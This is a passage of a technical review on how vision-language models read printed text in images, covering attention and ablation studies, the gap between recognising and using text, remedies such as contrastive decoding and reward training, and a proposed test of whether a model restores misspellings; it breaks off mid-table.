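Liu and colleagues, who built TextHalu-Bench, compared attention with errors across the layers of Qwen2.5-VL and Mini-Monkey. They examined the first token where an answer differed from the correct one. At each layer, they passed the model's intermediate vectors through its output step, as though the model had stopped there, to get probabilities for the wrong token and the right one. The layer's error score was the wrong token's probability divided by the sum of the two.

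Liu and colleagues also calculated how much of the attention among visual tokens went to areas containing text. On three benchmarks, layers that attended more to these areas had lower error scores. They call the correlation strong and say it suggests a causal relationship.

A correlation across layers is weak evidence of a cause, because layers differ in many ways besides attention. If attention to text and the ease of decoding the right word both increased with depth, they would be correlated even if changing the attention had no effect on the answer.

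The Qwen3-VL-4B probe found a difference in the same direction, but it is just as inconclusive. The highlighted area received slightly less attention in the quarter with nearly all the restored words (0.00009) than in the least similar half (0.00012). Neither study changed the attention to test its effect.

### Switching off the heads that look at text

Each layer has several attention heads, which work in parallel and can attend to different places. In *How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?*, Baek, Chang and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that attend to printed text as the model copies it. They hid a passkey, such as a number, in a long text, rendered the text as 2 to 12 images and asked the model for the passkey.

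Baek and colleagues counted a hit for an attention head when the model wrote a correct token of the answer and the head's strongest attention fell on the part of the image containing the answer. The head's score in each trial was the share of answer tokens with a hit. They called it an OCR head if its score averaged above 0.1 over 1,200 trials and was above 0.1 in at least a tenth of them.

Language models also have retrieval heads, which do a similar job when a model copies from typed text. The two groups overlap only partly. In Qwen2-VL-7B, 35% of the heads in at least one group were in both, and in InternVL2-8B, 13% were.

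To find out whether the heads matter, the team switched off the 20 highest-scoring ones of each kind and compared the effect with switching off 20 random heads. The scores are F1, in percent:

| Heads switched off | Qwen2-VL-7B, document images | Qwen2-VL-7B, typed text | InternVL2-8B, document images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3 | 58.0 | 39.1 |
| 20 OCR heads | 59.7 | 56.8 | 24.2 |
| 20 retrieval heads | 67.1 | 36.4 | 38.2 |
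| 20 random heads | 75.1 | 57.3 | 38.3 |

This is causal evidence because changing the heads made the answers worse. OCR heads mattered much more for document images than for typed text. But Qwen2-VL still scored 59.7% without them, so it must also read through other heads. Switching off only the top five OCR heads lowered its score by 2.2 points, barely more than the 1.1 points lost by switching off random heads.

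The name "OCR head" may be too narrow. *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (2026) reports that these heads, in four VLMs, can also be used to describe parts of an image that contain no text. A head's attention to the right word also doesn't show how the model identifies that word, because the model has to attend to it whether it copies the letters or guesses from a blurred outline.

### Removing the text signal

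Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Where Vision Becomes Text*, removed information about text directly from the vectors. They took photographs containing signs, labels and screens and made a copy of each with the text painted out. For each layer, they subtracted the model's vectors for the copy from those for the original. They then used principal component analysis to find the main directions in which these differences varied. In one middle layer of Qwen3-VL-4B, a single direction accounted for 72.9% of the variation.

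The researchers removed the part of each model's vectors that lay along these directions while the model answered questions about new photographs. If reading depends on the removed information, accuracy should fall. They tested five models from three families: three sizes of Qwen3-VL, Microsoft's Phi-4-multimodal and InternVL3.5-4B. The table gives the largest falls, in percentage points, for the four models they compared across datasets. The directions always came from the first set of photographs.

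| Model | Most sensitive layer for photographs | Photographs | OCRBench | Infographics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 18 of 36 | 69.6 | 30.8 | 22.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 26 of 28 | 62.4 | 20.0 | 72.0 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 8 of 32 | 44.3 | 4.0 | 18.0 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 2 of 36 | 75.3 | 69.0 | 29.0 |

In the larger Qwen3-VL-8B, removing the directions at layer 17 lowered reading accuracy from 92.0% to 42.3%. As a control, Steinberg and Gal repeated the procedure but painted out random areas without text instead of the text. Removing the resulting directions lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points, so editing the pictures doesn't explain the larger drop.

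The method also worked on other kinds of image, but unevenly. Phi-4 lost only 4 points on OCRBench, which hardly supports the paper's claim that all models showed substantial suppression.

Steinberg and Gal switched off the 93 attention heads in Qwen3-VL-4B that attended more to text than to the background. Reading accuracy fell by 8.2 points, compared with an average of 2.1 points when they switched off 93 random heads. Removing directions from the vectors had a much larger effect, so attention maps leave out much of what the model uses to read.

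#### Early and late removal

Steinberg and Gal conclude that the place where text enters the language model depends on the design. Qwen3-VL feeds image features into several early layers, and they locate its main text signal near the middle. Phi-4 and InternVL supply all the visual tokens at the start, and they locate the signal in the early layers. They add that InternVL can't separate reading from the rest of its vision, because removal at layer 2 damaged everything. The paper's own control results cast doubt on this (changes in percentage points):

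| Removal | Reading | Counting objects | Spatial questions | General questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, layers 17–19 | −56.2 | +4.3 | −2.0 | +1.0 |
| InternVL3.5-4B, layer 2 | −68.0 | −9.7 | −44.2 | −22.0 |
| InternVL3.5-4B, layers 19–22 | −73.2 | −0.5 | −3.7 | +1.0 |

Removal at layers 19–22 of InternVL hurt reading even more than removal at layer 2 but barely affected the other tasks. Steinberg and Gal list layers 19–22 as a control outside the model's reading bottleneck, but the result suggests that InternVL also has a fairly separate text signal in those layers. Alternatively, late removal may interfere with writing the word rather than reading it.

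These experiments show that reading depends on a text signal that researchers can find and remove. But the procedure removes everything that distinguishes images with text from images without it, including the letters, the word and its meaning. Repeating it with pairs such as "problem" and "prbolem" would isolate the difference in spelling, which is the difference that matters for rewriting.

*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) identifies 1,070 features in PaliGemma 2, an open Google model, that respond to text in images. The five strongest affect different OCRBench categories, including digit strings and meaningless text. If removing one feature made the model worse only at reading meaningless strings, that would be evidence that it reads them partly through a separate route.

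### Spelling and meaning in the vision encoder

Many VLMs use a vision encoder trained like CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions. If such an encoder turned printed words into meanings early, it could lose their exact spelling.

In *Textural or Textual*, Wang and Ma (2025) tested whether an encoder represents a word's meaning or its visual form, using images of two kinds of word pair. Synonyms, such as "big" and "large", share a meaning but look different, while paronyms, such as "adapt" and "adopt", look alike but differ in meaning. An encoder should place synonyms close together if it represents meaning, and paronyms if it represents form.

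Wang and Ma also measured the intrinsic dimension of the vectors at each layer, which is roughly the number of independent directions needed to describe them. In early layers, form and meaning competed. Later layers separated meanings better, but largely because they also separated spellings better. The vectors separated clearly by meaning only in the final block of layers.

In *Emergence of Text Readability in Vision Language Models*, Park, Chun and colleagues (2025) trained encoders of this type and tested them at 32 points during training. Each of the 3,000 test items had a caption, a picture of the scene it describes and an image of the caption as text. The encoders got steadily better at recognising objects from the start, but their ability to match an image of a caption to the typed caption appeared abruptly, after about 200 million training examples.

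By the end, the encoder matched more than 70% of the rendered captions to the right typed caption, but only about 10% to the picture of the scene. A larger encoder matched about 20% to the picture. Park and colleagues suggest that the encoder may recognise patterns in the text without understanding it. They also point out that training directly compares images with typed text but never with other images, which makes matching a rendered caption to a picture harder whether or not the encoder understands the text.

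Both studies suggest that these encoders represent what a word looks like better than what it means. If so, the preference for words that fit the sentence probably comes mainly from the language model. The encoder could still favour familiar letter patterns, since it learned from ordinary spelling. Neither study tested misspelled words, and developers often train the encoder further when they build a VLM.

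### Reading a word without using it

Many tests of reading ask a question about an image and score only the answer. To answer correctly, the model must find the right passage, recognise the words and use them. Suppose an invoice shows "Subtotal 410" and "Total 451". A model that can transcribe both lines may still answer "410" when asked for the total. This looks like a reading error if only the answer is scored.

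*VLMs Read Aloud* (Shi, 2026) measured how often this happens. The study took 300 questions from three collections and kept only the passages needed to answer them, so the model didn't have to search a long document. Shi rendered the passages with characters about 6 pixels high, then enlarged the same images to give character heights of 9, 15 and 24 pixels.

Each model answered every question from the original typed text, from the image, and from its own transcript of the image without seeing the image. It then made a second transcript with a different prompt, and Shi counted the evidence as recognised if the correct answer appeared there word for word. The read–use gap is the accuracy from the first transcript minus the accuracy from the image, calculated only on questions whose evidence was recognised.

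At 15 pixels, Qwen3-VL-8B recognised the evidence for 84% of the questions. On these, it answered 70.8% correctly from the original text, 66.4% from its own transcript and 55.7% from the image. The gap was 10.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.7 to 16.6. Results for some of the other models were as follows, with GPT-6.1 and Gemini 4 tested on 90 questions:

| Model | Evidence recognised | Accuracy from transcript | Accuracy from image | Gap |
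|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 62% | 52.7% | 41.4% | 11.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 88% | 73.5% | 59.5% | 14.0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 65% | 68.4% | 56.1% | 12.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 80% | 66.0% | 58.9% | 7.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking | 66% | 69.8% | 63.8% | 6.0 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B Thinking | 65% | 68.4% | 69.9% | −1.5 |
| GPT-6.1 | 93% | 76.2% | 72.6% | 3.6 |
| Gemini 4 | 98% | 81.8% | 84.1% | −2.3 |

Larger Qwen models recognised more text but were no better at using it. The gaps for the last four models could be due to chance.

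When Qwen3-VL-8B answered wrongly from the image, it usually named something else from the same passage, such as Brazil instead of Germany. Of its wrong answers, 71% appeared word for word in its transcript, so those were not misspellings of the right answer.

#### Ruling out other causes

World knowledge doesn't explain the gap. Shi made up records that gave people random passwords, cities and pets, so the model could not know the answers in advance. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 98.4% from its transcript and 83.0% from the image. About half of the wrong answers belonged to another person or category. Another 29% were near-misses of the correct spelling, so misreading caused some of the errors.

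The transcript's content also helped the model, beyond the extra tokens it added. Accuracy was 6.1 points higher when the answer started with the model's own transcript than when it started with an equally long row of dots, and 12.2 points higher than when it started with the transcript for another question.

#### More visual tokens from the same pixels

Qwen3-VL-8B needed larger images to answer questions from text than to recognize the text. On questions it could answer from typed text, recognition rose from 49% at 9 pixels to 86% at 15 and then levelled off. The accuracy of its answers from the image was 64% at 15 pixels and reached 81% at 24, which took 2.6 times as many visual tokens as 15 pixels.

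All sizes came from the same 6-pixel rendering, so enlarging added no detail. The model still read the enlarged text much better, either because each letter had more visual tokens or because the letters were closer in size to those in its training data. This result is relevant to the tests of compressed pages, which could not separate the effect of small letters from that of a small token budget.

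On real document pages where the evidence was text, Qwen3-VL-8B had no gap at 144 dots per inch but a 25.8-point gap at 48. When the evidence was a picture, answering from a transcript was worse at both resolutions. This may help explain why transcribing first helped models extract product codes but not answer questions about damaged images.

Shi also predicted, before seeing most of the results, that models with larger gaps would benefit more from transcripts of whole documents. The ranking of eight models largely matched this prediction, with a correlation of 0.86, though the uncertainty is wide (0.24 to 0.95). Shi also predicted which models would do better with a transcript than with page images, but was right for only three of seven.

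A method called ALOUD applies the finding by using the model's attention to locate pages that are probably relevant in a compressed document. It then enlarges and transcribes those pages and answers from the transcript. On documents compressed about fivefold, it raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 27.7% to 54.8%, close to the 58.5% it reached with the full original text.

#### When the characters become words

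Shi used two methods to study how information gets from the image to the answer. The first blocked attention from the question and answer to the passage, starting at different layers, and measured the loss. In Qwen3-VL-8B, information from the image reached the answer mainly between layers 14 and 30 of 36, compared with layers 12 to 28 for typed text. Steinberg and Gal's removal hurt this model most at layer 17, which is within both ranges.

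The second method, the logit lens, passes an intermediate vector through the model's output step to see which words it would produce. Shi applied it to the visual tokens and checked whether the word printed at each token's position in the image was among the top five. Printed words began to appear in the top five at layer 24, reached half their peak rate at layer 30 and peaked at layers 32 to 34. About 81% of the image's effect on the answer had occurred before layer 30.

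Typed text enters the model as words, whereas most of the information from an image reaches the answer before the logit lens can decode it as words. Shi suggests this is why a transcript helps. But the logit lens detects only information already in the form of the model's output. Earlier layers must hold some information about the text in another form, or the answer could not use it. The late appearance of words therefore doesn't show that the model recognises letters late, or that it reads letter by letter before the words appear.

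Shi also copied the later vectors back into earlier layers, but accuracy didn't improve. This should have helped if the only problem were that words form too late, though the earlier layers may be unable to use vectors from later ones.

The logit lens also gave direct evidence that many wrong answers aren't reading failures. At its peak, it decoded the correct answer's words from 17% of the visual tokens that showed them, whether or not the model answered correctly. The two cases differed at the position where the model writes its answer. There, the correct answer entered the top five at some layer in 98% of the correct cases and 68% of the wrong ones.

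### What reasoning adds

The models that reason before answering had small gaps or none. To test whether the reasoning was responsible, Shi inserted an empty reasoning section to make the models answer immediately. The gap rose from −1.5 to 11.2 points for GLM-4.1V-9B Thinking and from 6.0 to 13.1 points for Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking.

Much of the written reasoning was copied from the model's own transcript. In 87% to 88% of cases, the two shared at least six consecutive words. Shi then edited the reasoning and gave it back to the model. Versions that kept the answer preserved 58% to 97% of the benefit, even when most of the other words were gone, while versions without it preserved essentially none, no matter how much of the other reasoning they kept.

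The two models adopted the answer in the reasoning section far more often when it was correct. When the section contained only the correct answer, they adopted it 90% and 94% of the time, compared with 23% and 37% when it contained a wrong name or number from the same passage. The wrong suggestions still lowered accuracy from about 52% to 40% and 35%.

Reasoning can therefore help a model use text it has already recognised, but it may be risky with unusual spellings. On SceneFaith, a Thinking model copied "uher" correctly into its reasoning and then answered "usher". Shi's passages contained ordinary text, so they don't show how often a model that has written down a misspelling keeps it in its answer.

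## Attempts to make models transcribe faithfully

Researchers have tried to make models transcribe faithfully by changing the prompt, the way a model picks each token, its training, or the finished transcript. When a fix works, it helps show what caused the error. If a new instruction makes a model copy the misspelling "prbolem" from an unchanged image, the model already had enough information about the letters. If only a clearer image or a retrained vision encoder helps, that information was probably missing.

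### Telling the model not to correct

Lee and colleagues repeated part of their English test, this time telling two small models that the document might contain typos, scrambled words or random characters, and that they should copy everything and fix nothing. Scrambling then added 1.07 points to Qwen3-VL-4B's WER instead of 2.04, and 1.04 points to Qwen3.5-4B's instead of 1.48. Across both models and all three kinds of misspelling, the instruction cut the added errors by 30% to 48%.

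Part of that improvement is an artefact, because added errors are measured against the error rate on clean pages, and the instruction raised that rate too. The table shows total WER, in percent, instead.

| Model and prompt | Clean | Scrambled | Look-alike | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, ordinary prompt | 0.29 | 2.33 | 2.34 | 1.98 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, told not to correct | 0.66 | 1.73 | 1.99 | 1.79 |
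| Qwen3-VL-4B, same instruction, thinking on | 0.29 | 1.50 | 1.81 | 1.55 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, ordinary prompt | 0.25 | 1.73 | 1.88 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, told not to correct | 0.34 | 1.38 | 1.44 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, same instruction, thinking on | 0.44 | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.85 |

The instruction lowered WER on altered pages by 10% to 26%. The images were the same with and without the instruction, so the models must have had evidence about the letters that they weren't using before. The weighing rule predicts this, since a warning about typos makes misspellings less surprising. But WER doesn't show whether the drop came from fewer rewrites or fewer near misses.

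The rows with thinking switched on don't test reasoning, because Qwen3-VL-4B wrote none and Qwen3.5-4B wrote an empty reasoning section. Yet Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate on clean pages went from 0.66% back to 0.29%, so something other than reasoning can change these figures by a few tenths of a point. The instruction probably helps, since it lowered the total in all six comparisons, but how much it helps is uncertain.

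Liu and colleagues prompted the small model Mini-Monkey to reason before answering by first looking for the text in the picture. Its score on TextHalu-Bench rose by only 0.3 points, compared with 1.5 and 1.1 points on two benchmarks of mostly ordinary words. The prompt may have helped the model find text without helping it read odd strings. On SceneFaith's misspelled signs, two of the three Thinking models rewrote more than their ordinary versions did.

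Telling a model to transcribe exactly doesn't guarantee that it will, either. Karamolegkou and colleagues told the Qwen models to transcribe each page exactly and keep all characters and accents, but the models still replaced Greek and Arabic words with other real words.

Users can instead try to make the text in the image clearer, but the usual clean-up methods may increase errors. When Farazi and colleagues processed images of handwritten Arabic lines before giving them to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, sharpening lowered the character error rate (CER) from 70.4% to 67.2%. Removing noise, increasing the contrast and converting the image to pure black and white all raised it, possibly because they damaged the small dots that distinguish Arabic letters.

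### Favouring tokens that depend on the image

Contrastive decoding changes how the model picks each token. The model calculates the next token's probabilities twice, once with the image and once with the image missing or degraded. It then favours tokens that are more probable with the intact image. This requires no retraining but roughly doubles the computation per token.

Karamolegkou and colleagues tried two versions. M3ID (multi-modal mutual information decoding) removes the image for the second calculation. Its score for each token is equivalent to

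score = log p(token with image) + w × image gain.

The weight w starts at zero and grows as the transcript gets longer, because VLMs tend to rely less on the image as they write. In this study, w reached its maximum of 0.5 after about 20 tokens. VCD (visual contrastive decoding) uses the same formula with a constant weight of 1, but its second calculation uses a very noisy copy of the image. VCD also rules out any token with less than a tenth of the top token's probability.

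In the earlier invented example, the image raises the probability of "problem" from 40% to 50% and that of "prbolem" from one in a million to 40%. Ordinary decoding picks "problem". If each word were a single token, M3ID at full weight would favour "prbolem" by about 450 to 1. VCD could also select "prbolem", but it would exclude a misspelling with a probability of 4%, because its cutoff would be 5%.

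The same formula can make a misreading worse. If a smudge makes the P in "Pereira" look like an F, the image favours "Ferreira", and contrastive decoding pushes the model further towards the wrong name. It also reduces the influence of context when that context would have helped. It should therefore help most when the image is clear but the prior overrides it.

The table shows the change in median CER, in percentage points, so negative numbers are improvements. "n.s." marks changes that were not statistically significant.

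| Model and language | VCD | M3ID | Output restricted to the script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B, Greek | +0.25 (n.s.) | −1.06 | +74.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, Greek | +0.13 (n.s.) | −1.73 | +62.1 |
| olmOCR-2-7B, Greek | +1.31 | +2.30 (n.s.) | +57.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, Arabic | −2.95 | +7.76 | +0.09 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, Arabic | −0.50 | +2.91 | +0.11 |
| olmOCR-2-7B, Arabic | +0.55 (n.s.) | no result | −0.19 (n.s.) |

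M3ID helped the Qwen models in Greek and harmed them in Arabic, while VCD helped them only in Arabic. Neither helped olmOCR. The languages themselves may not explain the reversal, because the models read whole pages in Greek and single lines in Arabic.

These results are hard to reconcile with the measurements of image gain. In Greek, olmOCR's wrong words were almost as likely without the image as with it, so M3ID, which rewards image gain, should have helped olmOCR most. Instead, M3ID made 51 of its 90 pages worse and 33 better. Qwen3-VL-8B's wrong words had high image gain, yet M3ID improved 59 of its pages. This may be because M3ID's effect depends on the difference in image gain between the wrong token and the right one, which the researchers didn't measure.

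The program for the M3ID runs also barred the models from repeating any sequence of three tokens. This was meant to prevent loops, but it was a handicap because real pages repeat phrases. The comparison runs had the same restriction, so the Greek gains don't show that M3ID beats ordinary decoding without it.

#### Restricting the output to one script

The last column of the table shows the results of a simpler method, which blocks every token that contains characters from another script, such as Latin letters in a Greek text. This made Greek transcription much worse. Median CER rose by 12.0 points for DeepSeek-OCR and by at least 57.5 points for each of the other four VLMs.

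For Qwen3-VL-2B, the restriction left only 769 usable tokens in Greek, compared with 4,197 in Arabic, where it had almost no effect. The shortage of tokens seems to explain part of the damage, but not for DeepSeek-OCR, whose median CER in Arabic rose by 79.2 points even though it kept 3,426 tokens. The other models gained little in Arabic because they rarely wrote Latin letters in place of Arabic ones, so there was little to block.

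### Mixing in an earlier layer

Liu and colleagues had found that the layers of a VLM that attend more to text areas tend to favour the correct answer. Their remedy, Grounded Layer Correction, uses such a layer to adjust the output:

1. Find the parts of the image that receive the most attention from the question, and keep the top 128 visual tokens.
2. Discard those whose attention pattern hardly changes between the first and last layers, since these are probably background.
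3. Choose the layer that attends most to the remaining areas.
4. Before the model picks a token, replace its final vector with a mix of 90% final layer and 10% chosen layer.

On TextHalu-Bench, this method raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's score from 48.3 to 53.8, Mini-Monkey's from 46.5 to 50.6 and LLaVA-NeXT's from 27.9 to 28.5. Liu and colleagues attribute LLaVA-NeXT's small gain to its weak reading ability. The method reuses information already inside the model, so it can't supply letters that the model never recognised.

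The gains suggest that an earlier layer sometimes holds information about the printed text that the final layer has lost or overridden. They are weaker evidence that a layer is useful because it attends to the text. In tests on Mini-Monkey, randomly chosen middle layers also reduced errors on TextHalu-Bench, although they lowered scores on ordinary text. Without step 2, the gain was 3.3 points, compared with 4.1 when it was included.

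The method sometimes helps with ordinary words too. Mini-Monkey improved by 3.9 points on ST-VQA, a benchmark of mostly ordinary words, nearly as much as on TextHalu-Bench. Qwen2.5-VL-3B improved by only 0.3 points on ST-VQA, so its larger gain on TextHalu-Bench is better evidence that the method reduces reliance on familiar words. Using the chosen layer's vectors alone, without mixing, worked badly on every benchmark.

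### Training models to admit what they can't read

Two projects changed the training reward to discourage unmarked guesses. Both used a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). In GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same question, a program scores each one, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely.

He and colleagues used this method to train the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL to leave gaps for unreadable characters in KIE-HVQA's damaged documents. They first fine-tuned it on artificially damaged words with written-out reasoning, which taught it the task and the answer format. The reward then combined scores for the clear characters, the damaged but recognisable ones, and the final answer.

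| Training | Clear characters | Unclear characters | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 49.7 | 57.3 | 49.7 |
| Then rewarded for clear characters only | 50.6 | 44.2 | 53.3 |
| Then rewarded for the final answer only | 51.1 | 54.1 | 54.2 |
| Then rewarded for all three | 55.5 | 61.3 | 57.4 |

Most of the trained model's lead over other systems comes from fine-tuning, which brought its average score to 52.2%. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 58.1%. This second gain is better evidence that rewards can teach caution, because the model had already learned the format. But the reward has to cover the behaviour the user wants. When it covered only clear characters, the score on unclear ones fell by 13 points.

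The extra training barely affected ordinary reading. On three groups of questions from OCRBench, the model scored within two points of the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

Guan and colleagues trained a model to transcribe everything and tag the parts likely to be unreliable. They first trained it on automatically generated examples of tagging, then used a reward that balances accurate transcription against finding the errors. If only the tags were rewarded, the model could get a perfect score by writing nonsense and tagging all of it.

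On Blur-OCR, the trained model had a tag F1 of 0.685 but almost the same word accuracy as the untrained model. Training therefore made it much better at reporting its errors without improving its reading.

Neither project trained models to copy clearly printed misspellings. A model can learn to flag a smudge and still change "imploy" to "employ" without a tag, because a sharp image contains nothing it was trained to flag. Liu and colleagues trained Mini-Monkey on misleading questions, which raised its TextHalu-Bench score by 1.0 point, a quarter of the gain from Grounded Layer Correction.

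### Giving rare characters their own tokens

A rare Chinese character, like a misspelled English word, may have no token of its own, so a language model has to assemble it from fragments. In *TongGuOCR*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this in a VLM for Chinese historical documents by adding a token for each character in the training text that the original vocabulary split into pieces.

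Researchers compared models with and without the new tokens on 1,000 test pages. Accuracy here is 100% minus the rate of wrong, missing and extra characters.

| | Original vocabulary | With new tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80.9% | 86.1% |
| Accuracy, ignoring extra characters | 89.7% | 90.1% |
| Rare characters: share of those written that were right | 75.2% | 84.4% |
| Rare characters: share of those printed that the model found | 78.7% | 78.4% |

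About nine-tenths of the gain in accuracy from the new tokens came from the model writing fewer characters that weren't on the page. The model found no more rare characters than before, so the tokens apparently didn't make them easier to recognise. Extra common characters also became less frequent, so the earlier, longer spelling of rare characters may have been disrupting the whole transcript.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that single tokens could also make a model rely less on context. Their comparison doesn't test this, because it doesn't separate rare characters that fit the sentence from those that don't. Combining the new tokens with markers that show in which direction the next line begins raised accuracy to 89.7%, but the share of rare characters found rose only to 80.4%.

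This remedy is hard to apply to misspelled English. The original vocabulary already has a token for "problem", and adding a token for every possible misspelling would be impossible.

### Correcting the transcript afterwards

Another approach is to have a language model correct the transcript afterward. Karamolegkou and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-8B each system's transcript and three examples of corrected text, but not the page image. The table shows the change in median CER, in percentage points.

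| Transcript from | Greek | Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Tesseract | −0.90 | +2.24 |
| Kraken | −0.34 | +4.50 |
| LightOnOCR-1B | −0.33 (n.s.) | +2.27 |
| DeepSeek-OCR | −0.30 | +1.90 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | −0.28 | +0.87 (n.s.) |
| olmOCR-2-7B | +0.13 (n.s.) | +2.29 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −0.02 (n.s.) | +2.38 |

Correction significantly improved four of the seven Greek transcripts and worsened six of the seven Arabic ones. Kraken's Arabic transcript was the most accurate before correction and worsened the most. Its median CER more than doubled, and 2,298 lines got worse while only 185 improved. When a transcript is already accurate, a corrector has more chances to introduce errors than to fix them. The corrector also received the Arabic text one line at a time, so it had little context.

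Even the Greek improvements don't make the transcripts more faithful to the page, because the corrector works only from the transcribed text and its language prior. It can repair a garbled common word, but it can't detect a wrong surname or distinguish a transcription error from an old spelling that the printer intended.

A corrector trained on one system's errors may also fail on another's. *Can OCR-VLMs Read Devanagari?* describes a small model trained on 6,000 Hindi transcripts from the traditional program EasyOCR, each paired with the correct text. On clean images, it lowered EasyOCR's CER from 2.8% to 2.6% but raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's from 2.4% to 3.0% and DeepSeek-OCR's from 3.6% to 5.6%. The corrector had learned from EasyOCR's mistakes, which were often in numerals, whereas the VLMs had more trouble with joined consonants and small marks.

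### Using traditional OCR and a VLM together

A model correcting a transcript can check its changes against the image if it sees both. Farazi and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B an image of a handwritten Arabic line and Tesseract's transcript of it, and asked for a corrected version. The character error rate (CER) was 60.6%, compared with 69.2% for Tesseract alone and 70.4% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B alone.

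Two further tests show that the model used both the image and the transcript. Without the image, CER was 73.9%. When the model received the image with Tesseract's transcript of a different line, CER was 81.6%, worse than with no transcript. The wrong transcript made the model less faithful to the page, much as a strong prior does.

The combined method improved 36.4% of lines by more than one point and worsened 44.2%. It still had the better average because it did better on longer lines, which count for more in the total. It helped on printed Arabic but had little benefit or did harm on student handwriting and Maghribi-style manuscripts, where Tesseract's transcripts were less reliable.

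A more cautious approach would keep the two transcripts separate and have a person check where they differ. None of these studies tested this, but their error rates allow a rough estimate of the work involved. On a 600-word English page with scrambled words, Tesseract would make about 3 word errors and olmOCR-2-7B about 22, so the reviewer would have at most about 25 places to check. These would include every scrambled word that olmOCR restored, because Tesseract restored none in that benchmark.

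On the Greek scans, Kraken made 113 errors per 1,000 words and Qwen3-VL-8B made 200, including errors in accents, punctuation and page numbers. Their outputs could therefore differ in up to 313 places per 1,000 words, and checking them all would be close to proofreading the whole page. Checking differences also can't catch an error that both systems make. All seven systems misread the same word only 13 times in about 17,000 Greek words, but 946 times in about 33,000 Arabic words, and any two systems will share more errors than all seven do.

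## How to test which way a given model reads

Published tests rarely cover the exact model, type size and kind of text a user cares about, but users can run a similar test on their own model with a few thousand small images. Each image shows one short item, and the items vary in how much knowing the language helps the model read them. Comparing the model's accuracy across items, settings and type sizes shows how much it relies on that knowledge.

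The test should vary these things together, as Pelli and Tillman's reading experiment did. Varying each one separately would show how much it matters, but not whether one makes up for the loss of another.

### The items

Start with 300 common six-letter words and make four partners for each. One set might look like this:

| Item | Example | What knowledge of the language offers |
|---|---|---|
| Common word | market | A familiar word |
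| Rare word | marten (an animal like a weasel) | A word, but an unlikely one |
| Pronounceable non-word | temrak | Familiar letter patterns |
| Random string | rkmtea | Almost nothing |
| Misspelling | makret | A wrong answer, "market" |

Three of the partners are rearrangements of the common word, so they contain the same letters. The rare words can't be rearrangements, but as a group they should contain each letter about as often as the common words do. Otherwise one type of item could score lower just because it has more letters that are hard to tell apart.

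Swapping two neighbouring letters inside a word makes a better misspelling than substituting a look-alike letter, because a model can accidentally read the look-alike as the original. The test should exclude any set in which a rearrangement spells another word, and should use lowercase letters throughout.

Printing all the items in the same font and position works better than using photographs of real words, because some photographs are easier to read than others. In *On Vocabulary Reliance in Scene Text Recognition*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained a text recogniser on a limited list of words and tested it on photographs. It read 93.7% of the words on the list and 61.0% of the others. But a recogniser of the same design, trained only on random strings, also did better on the listed words, by about 10 points. It had never learned the list, so the photographs of those words were probably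 easier to read.

*Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) has tighter controls, using the same typography and centring the text at the same point for every word on a given background. Its word list is meant to contain words that occur at least once per million words of text. Rare words for this test should occur less often than that.

### Settings and sizes

Each item appears in three settings:

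- alone
- in a fitting sentence: "She buys fresh fish at the market."
- in an unfitting sentence: "He tied the laces on his left market."

The non-word, the random string and the misspelling go into the same sentences as the common word, so a fitting sentence for "temrak" is one that suggests "market". The rare word needs its own fitting sentence. The item goes at the end of the sentence, so that the model has already written the rest when it reaches the item.

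The test uses three letter heights, such as 10, 14 and 24 pixels. A short pilot can set them so that the model reads nearly all the random strings at the largest size and about half at the smallest. The large letters test whether the model lets context override clear visual evidence. The small ones test how much context helps when the evidence is weak, a benefit that large letters may hide. Similarly, Estes and Brunn found that people recognised letters much more easily in words and pronounceable non-words than in other strings when a mask followed, but that the advantage was small or absent without a mask.

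Five items, three settings and three heights make 45 combinations, or 13,500 images for 300 sets. A smaller version with only common words, random strings and misspellings, in all three settings but at two heights, needs 5,400. Sending each image in a new conversation prevents strange strings in one image from leading the model to expect them in the next. Moving the text by a few pixels from set to set prevents one unlucky alignment with the patch grid from affecting every item.

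### Prompt and scoring

A suitable prompt is "Transcribe the text in this image exactly as printed, including any spelling mistakes. Output only the text." It is better to ask for the whole line, even in the sentence settings, because when Lee and colleagues asked for a single highlighted word, the model sometimes gave another word from the page, such as "innovation" instead of "Leonardo".

Four categories, adapted from FaithC4's, cover the possible outputs for "makret":

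- Exact: "makret".
- Restored: the usual word, "market".
- Near miss: any other output within two edits of the printed item, such as "makrel".
- Other: everything else, including refusals and endless repetition.

The scorer should check for restored words before near misses, because "market" is two edits from "makret" and would otherwise count as a near miss. For rare words, the scorer should list likely replacements in advance, such as "market" and "martin" for "marten". The restored category does not apply to common words. Using only one test item per image makes it clear which word each error belongs to.

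Record letter accuracy too. For a six-letter item this is 1 minus the number of edits divided by six, counting at most six edits.

### What each way of reading predicts

A model that reads purely letter by letter would do equally well on all five items, in all three settings, at any given height. The next table compares this with the expected results for a model that relies heavily on context.

| Item | Letter-level reader, any setting | Context reader, alone | Context reader, fitting sentence | Context reader, unfitting sentence |
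|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common word | Same as random strings | Far better than random strings | Best score of all | Worse than alone |
| Rare word | Same as random strings | Better than random strings, with some commoner words instead | Better than alone | Worse than alone |
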